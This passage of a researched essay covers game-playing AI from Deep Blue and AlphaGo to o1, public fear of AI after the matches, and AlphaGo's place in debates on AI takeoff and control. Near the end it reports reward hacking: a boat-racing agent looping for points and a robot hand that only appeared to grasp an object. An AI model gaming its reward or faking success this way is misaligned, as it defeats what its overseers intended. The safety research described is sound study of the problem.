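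Brown says in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that he joined OpenAI with the idea that ChatGPT "doesn't really think before responding". A simple way to have a language model use more computation is to generate many answers and choose the most common. This raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped improving before 100 answers. For o1, released in 2024, OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model can detect a mistake partway through and go back. According to Brown's lecture, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours.

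The principle carried over from poker, but almost none of the algorithm did. Brown points out that poker methods are narrowly limited because they must consider every hand an opponent might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, but in *Stratego*, where each player hides 40 pieces, there are far too many possible arrangements to consider.

Others at OpenAI had the idea too. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown recalls telling Sutskever that language models would need some way of reasoning and that it would take a long time to find. Sutskever agreed about the need but thought finding one might not be that hard. Pachocki and Sidor were also working on reasoning models, so researchers from the poker and Dota projects ended up on the same problem. Brown thinks the method would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019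 language model, because a model has to be fairly capable before extra computation helps it.

Some of the lessons researchers took from games also held them back. Brown says that after AlphaZero, many people in reinforcement learning spent 2017 to 2021 trying to remove human data from training. He thinks this is partly why they overlooked language models, which learn first from enormous amounts of human writing. He no longer considers learning from scratch the right path for the foreseeable future, and notes that AlphaGo itself first learned from human games.

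## Press coverage, opinion and fear of AI after the matches

The public followed the matches in the news, and what people learned about AI depended largely on how the companies and journalists told the story.

### Conflict in 1997, cooperation in 2016

Bory compared how IBM, Google DeepMind and the media told the stories of Deep Blue's win in 1997 and AlphaGo's in 2016, using newspapers, specialist magazines, biographical books, the live broadcasts and the main documentaries. He found that IBM and the broadcasters presented the chess match as a fight between humankind and obscure hardware that played like a person. DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as transparent software that did not think like a person and that people could work with. Bory argues that stories about beauty and trust can affect how people accept intelligent systems in everyday life.

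Before Kasparov's 1997 match with Deep Blue, *Newsweek* billed him as the brain's last stand. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote of "the terrors to come". He was struck that in the second game "the machine played like a human", with nuance and subtlety, according to a passage reprinted in Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018). DeepMind used much gentler language before AlphaGo's 2017 match with Ke Jie, looking forward to AlphaGo and human professionals "striving together to discover the true nature of Go".

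Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, quotes that line but thinks Bory's contrast is superficial. Much of the 2016 coverage still described a contest of man against machine. AlphaGo also relied heavily on hardware, DeepMind kept the program out of the public's reach, and people saw both human and inhuman qualities in its play. Google's own post about the Seoul match supports this objection, since it celebrated a popular Weibo hashtag that translates roughly as "the final Go showdown between human and machine". Bory describes DeepMind's message well, but the public did not necessarily adopt it.

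Both companies also had to make a game look important. In a study of the Kasparov match cited by Minocher, Hamilton argued that promoters of chess machines avoid seeming trivial by presenting chess as a means to other ends. IBM talked about drug development, DNA and managing nuclear arsenals. Google said in its post that AlphaGo's goal was never only to win at Go, and mentioned climate change and diagnosing disease.

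In *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser complained about the "near-apocalyptic" tone of the AlphaGo coverage. He also pointed out that the Independent had called Lee Sedol the best human player in the world, although one ranking put him fifth.

Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening. The two countries' different understandings of Go or the Chinese government's control of the press may explain this. The same result could therefore support a frightening story or a reassuring one. Determining whether the match changed how either country's newspapers wrote about AI would require a comparison with articles from before the match.

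### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) draws on more than 3 million New York Times articles published between January 1986, long before the match, and May 2016. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who later suspected OpenAI of wanting to show that AI could crush humans, picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate it from pessimistic to optimistic, and mark which hopes and fears from a list it expressed.

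The share of articles that discussed AI was at its lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. But the share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s, and worries about jobs also grew sharply in the later years.

Chess was one of the keywords most closely associated with AI in the late 1990s, so Deep Blue clearly influenced the coverage. But the long rise in coverage began in 2009, twelve years after Kasparov's defeat and before the Watson and AlphaGo matches, so none of these matches set it off. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but mention the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a 2009 meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California. Horvitz had chaired the panel that held the meeting, so he may have been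 inclined to notice its influence. The clearest trace of a match is a hopeful 2013 article about using Watson to help doctors at the Cleveland Clinic make diagnoses.

The study can't isolate AlphaGo's effect on fear, because its data end eleven weeks after the last game in Seoul and Fast and Horvitz grouped the articles by year. As an invented example, if 6% of AI articles normally mention losing control and the figure doubles to 12% for the two months around a match, the figure for the year is 7%, assuming the newspaper publishes the same number of AI articles every month. A reader of the yearly chart would see a small increase within a slow rise and miss the two-month spike.

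Mentions of the fear of losing control are also few, with only 231 in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if at least one of its three readers ticked the box. When they checked this rule on fears about military uses of AI, it caught every relevant paragraph, but about a fifth of those it flagged were not relevant. Requiring two readers to tick the box removed these mistakes but missed 41% of the relevant paragraphs. Wrongly flagged paragraphs probably don't create a trend unless readers made more of these mistakes for recent articles. Fast and Horvitz also found the same rise in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015, which makes the trend more believable. The fear of losing control was therefore growing before AlphaGo's first match.

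In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied five major newspapers from 2009 to 2018, a period that includes more than two years after the Seoul match. They found that business was one of the dominant topics, which suggests that by then AI news was often about companies and products, not just contests.

A British Science Association poll from the week of AlphaGo's win found that 60% of the public feared AI would take over jobs and 36% feared it would destroy humanity, according to *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016). Conn, who wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned about the dangers of AI, said the win did not help to ease such fears. But polls take time to conduct, so this one had probably finished before AlphaGo clinched the match. It is better evidence of what British people feared beforehand than of how they reacted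 to the win.

### Alarm in South Korea

South Koreans took the defeat harder. Gizmodo reported that after the first game Jeong Ahram, the lead Go reporter of the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, told New Scientist that the night had been "very gloomy" and that many people drank alcohol. *Reality check*, an editorial in The Korea Herald, said that many Koreans feared AI would soon replace people in intellectual jobs, and that some even feared for humanity's existence. It argued that these fears were overblown and expressed more concern about how far South Korea lagged behind other advanced countries in AI.

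Sang Won Lee, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Category Sentiment Analysis for Social Opinion Related to Artificial Intelligence on Social Media*, measured emotions in readers' comments on Naver, South Korea's leading web portal. They counted the articles that mentioned artificial intelligence on each day of 2016 and 2017, and treated days with unusually high counts as events. They searched for the full Korean term because "AI" also stands for avian influenza. This gave them 11 events with 171,454 comments. A neural network classified each comment as happiness, anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise or neutral.

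When DeepMind announced the match against Lee Sedol in January 2016, most of the emotion categories had similar shares of the comments. Happiness and anger both rose during the match, and many people left messages of support for Lee. Anger declined over the next two years, and fear was rare throughout the period.

The categories behind this apparent evidence of a brief alarm are unreliable. The network sorted only 74% of its test examples correctly and, according to its developers, tended to label satire as happiness. In October 2017, for example, the StarCraft professional Song Byung-gu played four programs at Sejong University in Seoul. The network classed 163 of the 547 comments as happy and 18 as fearful, but several of the happy ones were people laughing at how badly the programs had played. The events also changed. Most of those in 2017 concerned products such as smart speakers and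 phones, which gave people less to be angry about, and some of the anger in December 2016 was about the previous government's handling of an animal disease. Sang Won Lee and colleagues could time a reaction to within days, but they were comparing different people's comments on different news.

Only one of the Korean studies questioned the same people before and after the match. In *Social networks and inference about unknown events*, Bae, Cha and colleagues (2017) surveyed students at Seoul National University to test whether people's friendship networks affect how well they predict events. Of the 43 students in the main analysis, 33 had expected Lee to win all or most of the games, and only 10 predicted that AlphaGo would win the first. A month after the match, about 80% of the 37 remaining participants rated AlphaGo the stronger player. This is the cleanest measurement of an effect, because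 the students' opinions moved with the results. But Bae and colleagues asked about skill at Go, not fear of AI, and their sample was small and came from one elite university.

The Korea Press Foundation's surveys suggest that worry about jobs grew after the match. In April 2017 the foundation asked 1,041 people in their twenties to fifties about the next industrial revolution, and 89.9% expected it to shrink the job market, according to a Yonhap report carried by SGGP News. That was up 24.3 points from 65.6% a year earlier, about a month after the match. The number should have fallen if the match had caused only a brief fright. Even so, more respondents saw the change as good for humanity than worried about their own jobs.

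By then South Koreans were talking about a "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a vague term for the spread of AI, robots and connected machines through the economy. The historian Mi-seon Maeng studied this phrase and another buzzword, the "AlphaGo shock", in *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society* (2018). A year after the match, Korea Exposé linked the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to the defeat and to the government's promise of a trillion won, and called it a buzzword "no one quite understands". Korea Exposé cited a survey in which 90% of Korean firms knew little or nothing about the idea and around 70% weren't preparing for it.

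The match therefore probably had a lasting effect on opinion in South Korea indirectly, by giving the government and the press a reason to talk about automation. A year of that talk worried people more than the games had. The increase can't be credited to AlphaGo alone, because the question was about an industrial revolution and companies were constantly launching AI products. AlphaGo was also one of seven main subjects that Soo-Sang Lee, a library scientist, found in 525 articles about AI published in two Korean newspapers between January 2016 and June 2017 (*Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles*). The others included research, companies and the uses of AI.

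### What happened to the players

Lee Sedol retired in 2019. He said on television the following year that AlphaGo had influenced his decision, and that he thought his one win against it had been luck (Kim, in *Lee Sedol*). In 2024 he told the New York Times that losing to AI had meant his "entire world was collapsing". According to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*, which quotes the interview, he had seen Go as an art and an extension of his personality. He had come to believe that AI was unbeatable and that he would always be second-best.

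He was kinder about AlphaGo in March 2024, when he took part in the 20th anniversary of Google's Korean office. Lee wrote on the company's blog that he was amazed at how brilliantly the program had played, that the match had made Go more popular in Korea, and that he was optimistic about AI as long as people set clear principles for it. He was a guest of the company whose program had beaten him, so his remarks to the newspaper are probably a better guide to how the defeat felt. The two accounts don't contradict each other, though, since in another interview that year, Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he said AlphaGo had played so well that it created a sense of alienation.

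The match wasn't the only cause of Lee Sedol's retirement, since he continued as a professional for about three years. If his main reason was that he could never again be the best, he would have faced the same problem without playing in Seoul, because Tencent's program and AlphaGo's successors were beating every human player by 2018. But playing the match made the problem personal for him, and made him the person people asked about it.

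Kasparov's opinion of the machine that beat him changed over time. After losing the first game in 1996, he wrote that he could smell "a new kind of intelligence across the table". In 1997 he explained his low spirits by saying that he was afraid when he saw something "well beyond my understanding" (both quoted in Wei, *Chasm of comprehension*). That week he also suspected that people had helped Deep Blue. According to Bunk, he later said that at its finest moment the machine had "played like a god". In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a computer.

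Ordinary Go players were curious rather than frightened. Minocher read 837 posts from 2016 to 2020 on a Reddit Go forum, all with "AlphaGo" in the title, along with the American Go Association's newsletters. An editorial in *Nature*, published the day DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui, had said that intuitive machines would "demand faith", but the players wanted evidence. Many thought that Fan was not the opponent who mattered and doubted that AlphaGo could beat Lee.

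One forum user asked, "What can AlphaGo do for the game?" The most popular answer was that a strong program could analyse endgames, create practice problems and show amateurs their mistakes. The American association also asked chess grandmasters how they had adapted. One said a computer now did the work of the seven or eight players who might once have helped him prepare for a game. These were mostly English-speaking enthusiasts who chose to write about AlphaGo, so they can't represent Korean professionals, who had more to lose.

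DeepMind kept AlphaGo private, so it could do few of these things for players. They instead helped build an open program, Leela Zero, using DeepMind's published ideas. Leela, the first strong Go program open to everyone, had become available in 2017.

The change in professional play is the most lasting effect on people that anyone has linked to these matches. Access to the programs probably did more to cause it than the result in Seoul, which mainly convinced players that the programs were worth copying. In 2016 professionals learned that a program could beat them, but they couldn't use it to study their own games. From 2017 they could enter any position and see which move a program stronger than they were would play. Lee told Asia Economy that AI had changed how people learn Go, once an art studied by pondering alone. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game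 Playing* reports that the defeats let people rethink their moves.

### Did the alarm last?

The philosopher Primož Krašovec offers a reason why alarm after the matches might fade (Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*). He argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so when a program does something clever, they feel that it ought to be aware. Because they are sure it isn't, they decide that it was never intelligent. Krašovec finds many examples in what critics have written about AlphaGo since 2016. People who reason this way have less reason to fear a Go program. His examples come from academic books, though, so they are weak evidence of what the Korean public thought.

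The conclusion fits Britain and the United States fairly well, since no one has measured a lasting change there that began with a match, but it doesn't fit South Korea. Two recent Korean surveys show how common worry about AI's effect on work still is. The civic group Gapjil 119 commissioned a poll of 1,000 office workers in October 2025, reported in AJP's *SURVEY*, and the Federation of Korean Industries published a survey of young people in August 2026, described in The Korea Times' *Young people expect AI to replace desired jobs within 5 years* (2026).

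| Date | People asked | What they expected or feared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April 2016 | Korean adults | The next industrial revolution will shrink the job market | 65.6% |
| April 2017 | 1,041 Korean adults | The same | 89.9% |
| April 2017 | The same people | It will threaten their own job | 76.5% |
| October 2025 | 1,000 office workers | AI will eventually replace their own job | 48.2% |
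| August 2026 (published) | Young job seekers and workers | AI will probably replace or reduce their current or desired jobs within five years | 53.9% |

The surveys asked different questions, so the lower figures in the last two rows don't show that Koreans became less worried. It is easier to agree that AI threatens a job than that AI will replace it, and the 2026 question set a five-year limit. The surveys show that worry about jobs was already widespread in South Korea five years before ChatGPT.

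Koreans' reasons for fearing AI have become more concrete. In 2017 they were worrying about a revolution that few of them could define. In 2026 the Korea Times published the young people's answers alongside hiring figures. At 113 large companies that disclosed these figures, the number of new employees fell 15.3%, from 109,456 in 2023 to 92,680 in 2025, though a weak economy could also explain much of that fall. In the 2025 survey, 77.9% of office workers feared that AI would make the labour market more unequal and concentrate wealth.

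In 2026 polls, majorities of Americans said they were worried about AI. People now cite jobs, misuse and the loss of human control. Concerns about jobs and control were already growing in the New York Times before the match in Seoul, and people no longer need a contest to imagine these risks, because they use the programs themselves. Psychiatrists have begun to write about "AI anxiety", and the review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* connects it with AI's power to reshape jobs, identities and people's prospects. It emphasizes generative AI, which writes and converses. Lee Sedol described a similar loss of identity, but the program that beat him could only play Go.

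## What AlphaGo changed in the argument about AI risk

People who worried that AI might escape human control already had institutions, donors and long-running quarrels before AlphaGo's first public match. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, met Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley. The transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2013), begins with Karnofsky explaining that he and his friends kept telling each other that MIRI had a bad strategy. One of those friends was Dario Amodei, who later worked on safety at OpenAI.

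Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought AI risk to a much wider audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial. DeepMind's founders signed the letter, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. OpenAI was founded that December. The debate was therefore under way before the Seoul match, but the match could supply evidence on two disputed questions, how soon AGI would come and how abruptly. These questions are separate, since AGI could be a century away and still emerge over a single week.

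### When would Go fall?

After DeepMind published the Fan Hui result in January 2016, several researchers said it had come early. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quotes Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had not expected computers to master Go so soon. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade.

The ten-year figure comes largely from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs. In 2014 a reporter asked him when a machine would beat a top player without a handicap, and he answered "maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like to make predictions. Others who knew the field gave quite different dates.

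| Forecast made | Forecaster | When a program would beat the best players |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, designer of Deep Blue's chips | About 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | 2015 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Perhaps 2024 |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | About 2024 |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, who built poker programs | 2020 at the latest |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017, so Hsu's and Yamashita's predictions were nearly right and Bowling's was right. Experts had never agreed that a computer victory at Go was ten years away. DeepMind had a reason to prefer the pessimists' forecasts, because they made its achievement look larger.

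Yamashita and Bostrom both extrapolated from a trend, but their predicted dates were nine years apart. Bostrom counted ranks and observed that amateur-level programs were gaining about one a year. His date may have been later partly because the nine professional ranks are much closer together in strength than the amateur ones, so counting ranks made the last stretch look longer than it was. Yamashita was also a little lucky, because progress slowed after 2011 and he would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2014.

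Forecasters no longer expected Lee to win by the time the match began. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and users of Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Both figures had been steady for weeks, so anyone who changed their mind about AI because of AlphaGo had better reason to do so in January, after reading DeepMind's paper, than in March.

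The best-known survey of expert opinion can't show whether the match changed that opinion, because it has no answers from the same people before the match. In the months after the match, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading conferences in 2015. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within about 45 years. The forecast also depended heavily on wording. When Grace's team asked some of the researchers about every *occupation* instead of every task, which ought to mean nearly the same thing, the answer was about 120 years.

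In their survey, Grace's team asked when a program would beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as a human professional plays in a lifetime. The typical answer was around 18 years, so the respondents didn't regard Go as solved.

### Jump or trend?

Elo ratings are the natural way to measure Go programs, but they can make fast progress look slow. The chance of one player beating another depends on the gap between their ratings:

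odds of A beating B = 10<sup>(A's rating − B's rating) / 400</sup>

*Performance Trends in AI* (2017) points out that steady growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. At that rate, a program's odds against a given earlier version more than triple every year, so even a straight line on an Elo chart represents rapid progress.

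That rate of 200 points a year comes from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017. He used it in a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, where he placed AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That puts the 2012 program at roughly 2,000. The table adds 200 points a year to that rating and compares the results with DeepMind's published ratings.

| Version of AlphaGo | DeepMind's rating | Trend for that year | Years ahead of trend |
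|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 2,600 | 3 |
| Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 2,800 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 3,000 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,000 | 11 |

The later rows probably overstate the lead. DeepMind rated its strongest versions mostly on games against each other, which tends to exaggerate differences. Christiano also attributed at least two years of the lead to better hardware during play, but his best guess still put AlphaGo Zero about ten years ahead.

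Hardware also matters for the first row. The version that beat Fan ran on far more hardware than any earlier Go program. On a single machine with eight graphics processors, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2,890, only about a year and a half ahead of the trend line. *Performance Trends in AI* interprets DeepMind's tests as showing that exponential growth in hardware produces roughly linear growth in Elo, so a company willing to spend a hundred times more than its rivals can gain a few years of progress at once.

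The win over Fan felt like a bigger leap because other Go programs had barely improved since 2012. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo could beat the best of them even after giving them four free moves at the start. But other programs had recently begun to improve again. Zen briefly reached a much higher rank on a public server in January 2016 after adding neural networks, and Facebook's program had climbed two or three ranks in a few months with one or two people working on it. Neural networks were improving programs across the field, and DeepMind had the most people and computers to develop them.

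On the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, Yudkowsky wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of trend. According to the table, he overestimated the lead by about seven years. But his figure fits AlphaGo Zero, which came out 21 months later. Much of the later argument between him and his critics was about the difference between the two dates.

### Yudkowsky's reading of the match

Yudkowsky also wrote that January that AlphaGo was a sign of AGI coming soon, whereas Deep Blue had not been. People play Go largely by intuition. If neural networks could match that intuition, he thought, human intelligence was probably less complicated than it seemed, and existing methods had already begun to capture its basic principles.

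A reader in the forum thread *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that this argument "proves too much". When programs beat the champions of checkers and chess, someone could have said that search was the foundation of intelligence and the rest was engineering. Yet the chess methods failed at Go for another two decades, even though Go players use the same brains as chess players. The objection works well against anyone who saw AGI in Deep Blue, whose chips could only play chess, but less well against the same claim about AlphaGo, because by the end of 2017 AlphaZero had learned chess and shogi with the same method. That result does not settle how well the method works outside games.

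During the Seoul match, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that one lesson for AI risk was that people can lose to a stronger intelligence without noticing. AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so the boards looked even to professionals while Lee's chances were shrinking. Yudkowsky compared the professionals to someone in the 11th century looking at a diagram of an air conditioner, who would not know enough physics to see that it would cool a house. He thought people were about as likely to spot AlphaGo's mistakes as to beat the stock market by eye.

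His other lesson was that AI spends little time at the human level. DeepMind had gone from beating a European champion to beating Lee in five months, and Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first visitor to overpopulation in that time. (The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.)

Then Lee won the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated his post, and suggested that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs". A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, called this nonsense and said that AlphaGo was simply somewhat better than Lee.

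Later research supports Yudkowsky's phrase more than his stock-market comparison. In 2022 and 2023 researchers found strange strategies that reliably beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. An American amateur learned one of them and won 14 games out of 15. So top programs are superhuman against ordinary play but not against every strategy, and people can learn to see their mistakes.

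### AlphaGo Zero and fast takeoff

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about *fast takeoff*, the idea that AI could go from below human level to far above it in a very short time. Yudkowsky calls this "foom" and expects it to happen inside a single project. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry did, with many people building on each other's inventions over decades, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Both therefore had a stake in how AlphaGo Zero was interpreted when DeepMind published it in October 2017.

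In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He understood Hanson to believe that AI could not race ahead because it would need the knowledge people had built up in each field. Centuries of Go knowledge should have been such a barrier, but AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on components from many specialised suppliers, and DeepMind had needed almost none. The speed impressed Yudkowsky most. In two years, Go programs went from not coming close to a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest. They did this without improving their own code, although such self-improvement had been the centre of his case in 2008.

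He conceded that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo, because events had turned out more extreme than his own position.

DeepMind had achieved most of AlphaGo Zero's gain over the version that played Lee while still using human data, so the point about human knowledge is weaker than it looks. But human games did turn out to be unnecessary, which few people had expected.

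DeepMind's lead didn't last long either. Tencent and the volunteers behind Leela Zero soon built strong programs from its published ideas. Yudkowsky could answer that DeepMind published its methods because little was at stake, and that a company close to AGI might keep its methods secret. That is a fair reply, but it means we can't use the Go results to estimate how long a secret lead would last.

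Hanson answered a day later. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool but denied that it was much evidence about AGI. He argued that computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Programmers still solve most problems by combining many tools, and most of the work is managing the resulting complications. Finding one more tool didn't show that the next would be the last one needed. Go is a single task, but a fast takeoff would require a small project to outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy.

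Robin Hanson had made a similar case to Open Philanthropy in April 2016, five weeks after the Seoul match. *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016) records him comparing intelligence to an economy. He said Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but only a small one over the world's other firms. He also expected rivals to copy or trade for any breakthrough, as earlier rivals had with farming and steam power.

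Hanson is right that Go is narrow, but he gave the result too little weight. A reader pointed out that AlphaGo Zero improved by removing complicated parts, which someone who thinks capability comes from complexity should not expect. Another reader said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would change their mind.

Language models have since provided much of that record. A single general-purpose model can now write code, play chess and solve olympiad mathematics, whereas Hanson's view would suggest a separate tool for each. This counts against his view of how general simple methods can be. The same period also counts against Yudkowsky's idea of a single project leaving everyone else behind, because several companies have models of similar strength. OpenAI's model won the first chess tournament that Google held between them, in 2025.

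### The missing fire alarm

In another essay that October, Yudkowsky argued that AI has no equivalent of a fire alarm, because no event before AGI itself would persuade everyone that it was close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students sitting alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to notice responded only 10% of the time. He thought a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without looking foolish, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

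AlphaGo was one of his main examples. People used to say that computers would master Go only when AGI was near. AlphaGo's victory suggested to him that general techniques were going further than expected, but others could say that Go had turned out to be easy, as they had said of chess. He admitted that he didn't know whether a Go victory usually comes ten years before AGI, and told his readers that they didn't know either.

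He also described asking a panel of prominent researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. They fell silent, and only two eventually answered. One predicted that programs would not reach 80% or 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Programs did so in 2019, not long after the deadline.

The two essays are consistent. In one, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero as evidence of how fast AI might improve once progress was under way. In the other, he denied that AlphaGo was a clear signal that anyone could use to set a date.

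The argument has held up fairly well on dates, about which experts still disagree. Its claim that people won't act without a shared signal is less convincing. Within days of a Go match, which Yudkowsky considered ambiguous evidence, South Korea's government concluded that the country should build AI faster and announced a trillion won in funding.

### Christiano's training scheme

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, dated 19 October 2017, Christiano proposed using AlphaGo Zero's training loop, in which the network learns from its own search, to build AI that stays under human control.

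Christiano suggested replacing the search with something like thinking for longer. Suppose a system can answer simple questions and someone asks it where a region should build a hospital. It calls copies of itself to answer smaller questions about where people live, how far they travel and what land costs, then combines the answers. Training then teaches the system to give the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from a stronger system.

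The scheme is attractive because nobody has to write down a score for the system to maximise. Christiano thought such scores were a main source of danger, because it isn't clear how to write one that captures what people care about. If the system starts out trying to be helpful, and thinking longer doesn't change that, it could become very capable and remain helpful. He warned that AlphaGo's own search would not work for this, since a search that pursued a simple goal in the real world would not preserve the system's intentions.

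His critics noted that the training step might itself introduce dangerous behaviour, and that making this step safe looked like the hardest part. Every game of Go also ends with a winner, even if both sides play badly, so the real result keeps correcting the network. A system that learns from its own longer reasoning has no such check. A reply on the same page granted that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this respect. Yudkowsky objected that harmless parts need not add up to a harmless whole. If each copy works on one small piece of a calculation, none of them may be able to tell what the whole calculation is for.

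Another concern was how much longer Christiano's method would take. One reader estimated how long OpenAI would need to build a safe AGI with a strict version of the method, compared with an unsafe one. The reader gave only a 5% chance that the safe one would take at most twice as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. Christiano had written in 2017 that the basic strategy had perhaps a 50% chance of eventually working for one common kind of AI. These estimates rest on little more than judgement. Researchers still took the method seriously, and a later comparison of proposals for safe advanced AI included at least three that relied on this kind of amplification.

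### What they have said since

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson called AlphaGo a "lump", meaning a larger step than steady progress would produce, but said computing had produced lumps like it for seventy years. He compared the excitement with earlier AI booms, when people had also pointed to astonishing demonstrations. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and that building a research field to prepare for it made as much sense as asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war. His argument about booms was reasonable in 2019, but his forecast looks poor now, given what general-purpose models can do.

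Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo in 2021. Christiano argued that computer Go had been open to a sudden jump because hardly anyone had invested in it, so a company that arrived with money and good ideas could leap ahead. He expected fewer such jumps in technologies that matter to the economy, because many firms already spend heavily on them. He conceded that if AI research itself improved the way AlphaZero had, the change would be extremely fast.

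Yudkowsky distrusted the trend line because he suspected that someone had searched through past data for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014. He also grew tired of hearing that AlphaGo should have surprised him, and wanted Yudkowsky either to stop treating AlphaGo as support for his own view or to offer predictions they could bet on.

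The central disagreement about what AlphaGo means for AI risk is probably whether AGI will come from a neglected corner of research or from an industry that is already spending enormous sums. Go is a good model for the first case and a poor one for the second, and so far AI has developed much more like an industry.

### Safety research that used games

In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a program seeking points would also finish the race. Instead the program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

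This is the problem that Christiano hoped to avoid, a written score that fails to capture what its author wanted. In June 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a different remedy. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to give each clip a total reward, *R*, that explains the choices:

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e<sup>*R*₁</sup> / (e<sup>*R*₁</sup> + e<sup>*R*₂</sup>)

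If the network gives the clips totals of 2 and 1, it predicts that the person will choose the first one 73% of the time. When the person chooses the second, training adjusts the totals. The program then learns to earn the predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. The method failed with a simulated robot hand, which learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

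In November 2017 DeepMind's safety researchers released a set of tiny grid-based games for testing AI programs for safety failures. In some of the games, the program saw one score while the researchers kept a second, hidden score that measured what they wanted. Two standard learning programs did poorly on the tests.

None of this safety work used Go, where a program that wins has done what its makers wanted. Researchers needed games in which a program could score well without doing what its makers intended. They used Atari games, other simple video games and simulated robots, following DeepMind's Atari research rather than any public match. The method of learning from people's choices later became a standard part of training chatbots, so the most influential safety work on games came from experiments that were not public matches.

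### Teams, grants and laws

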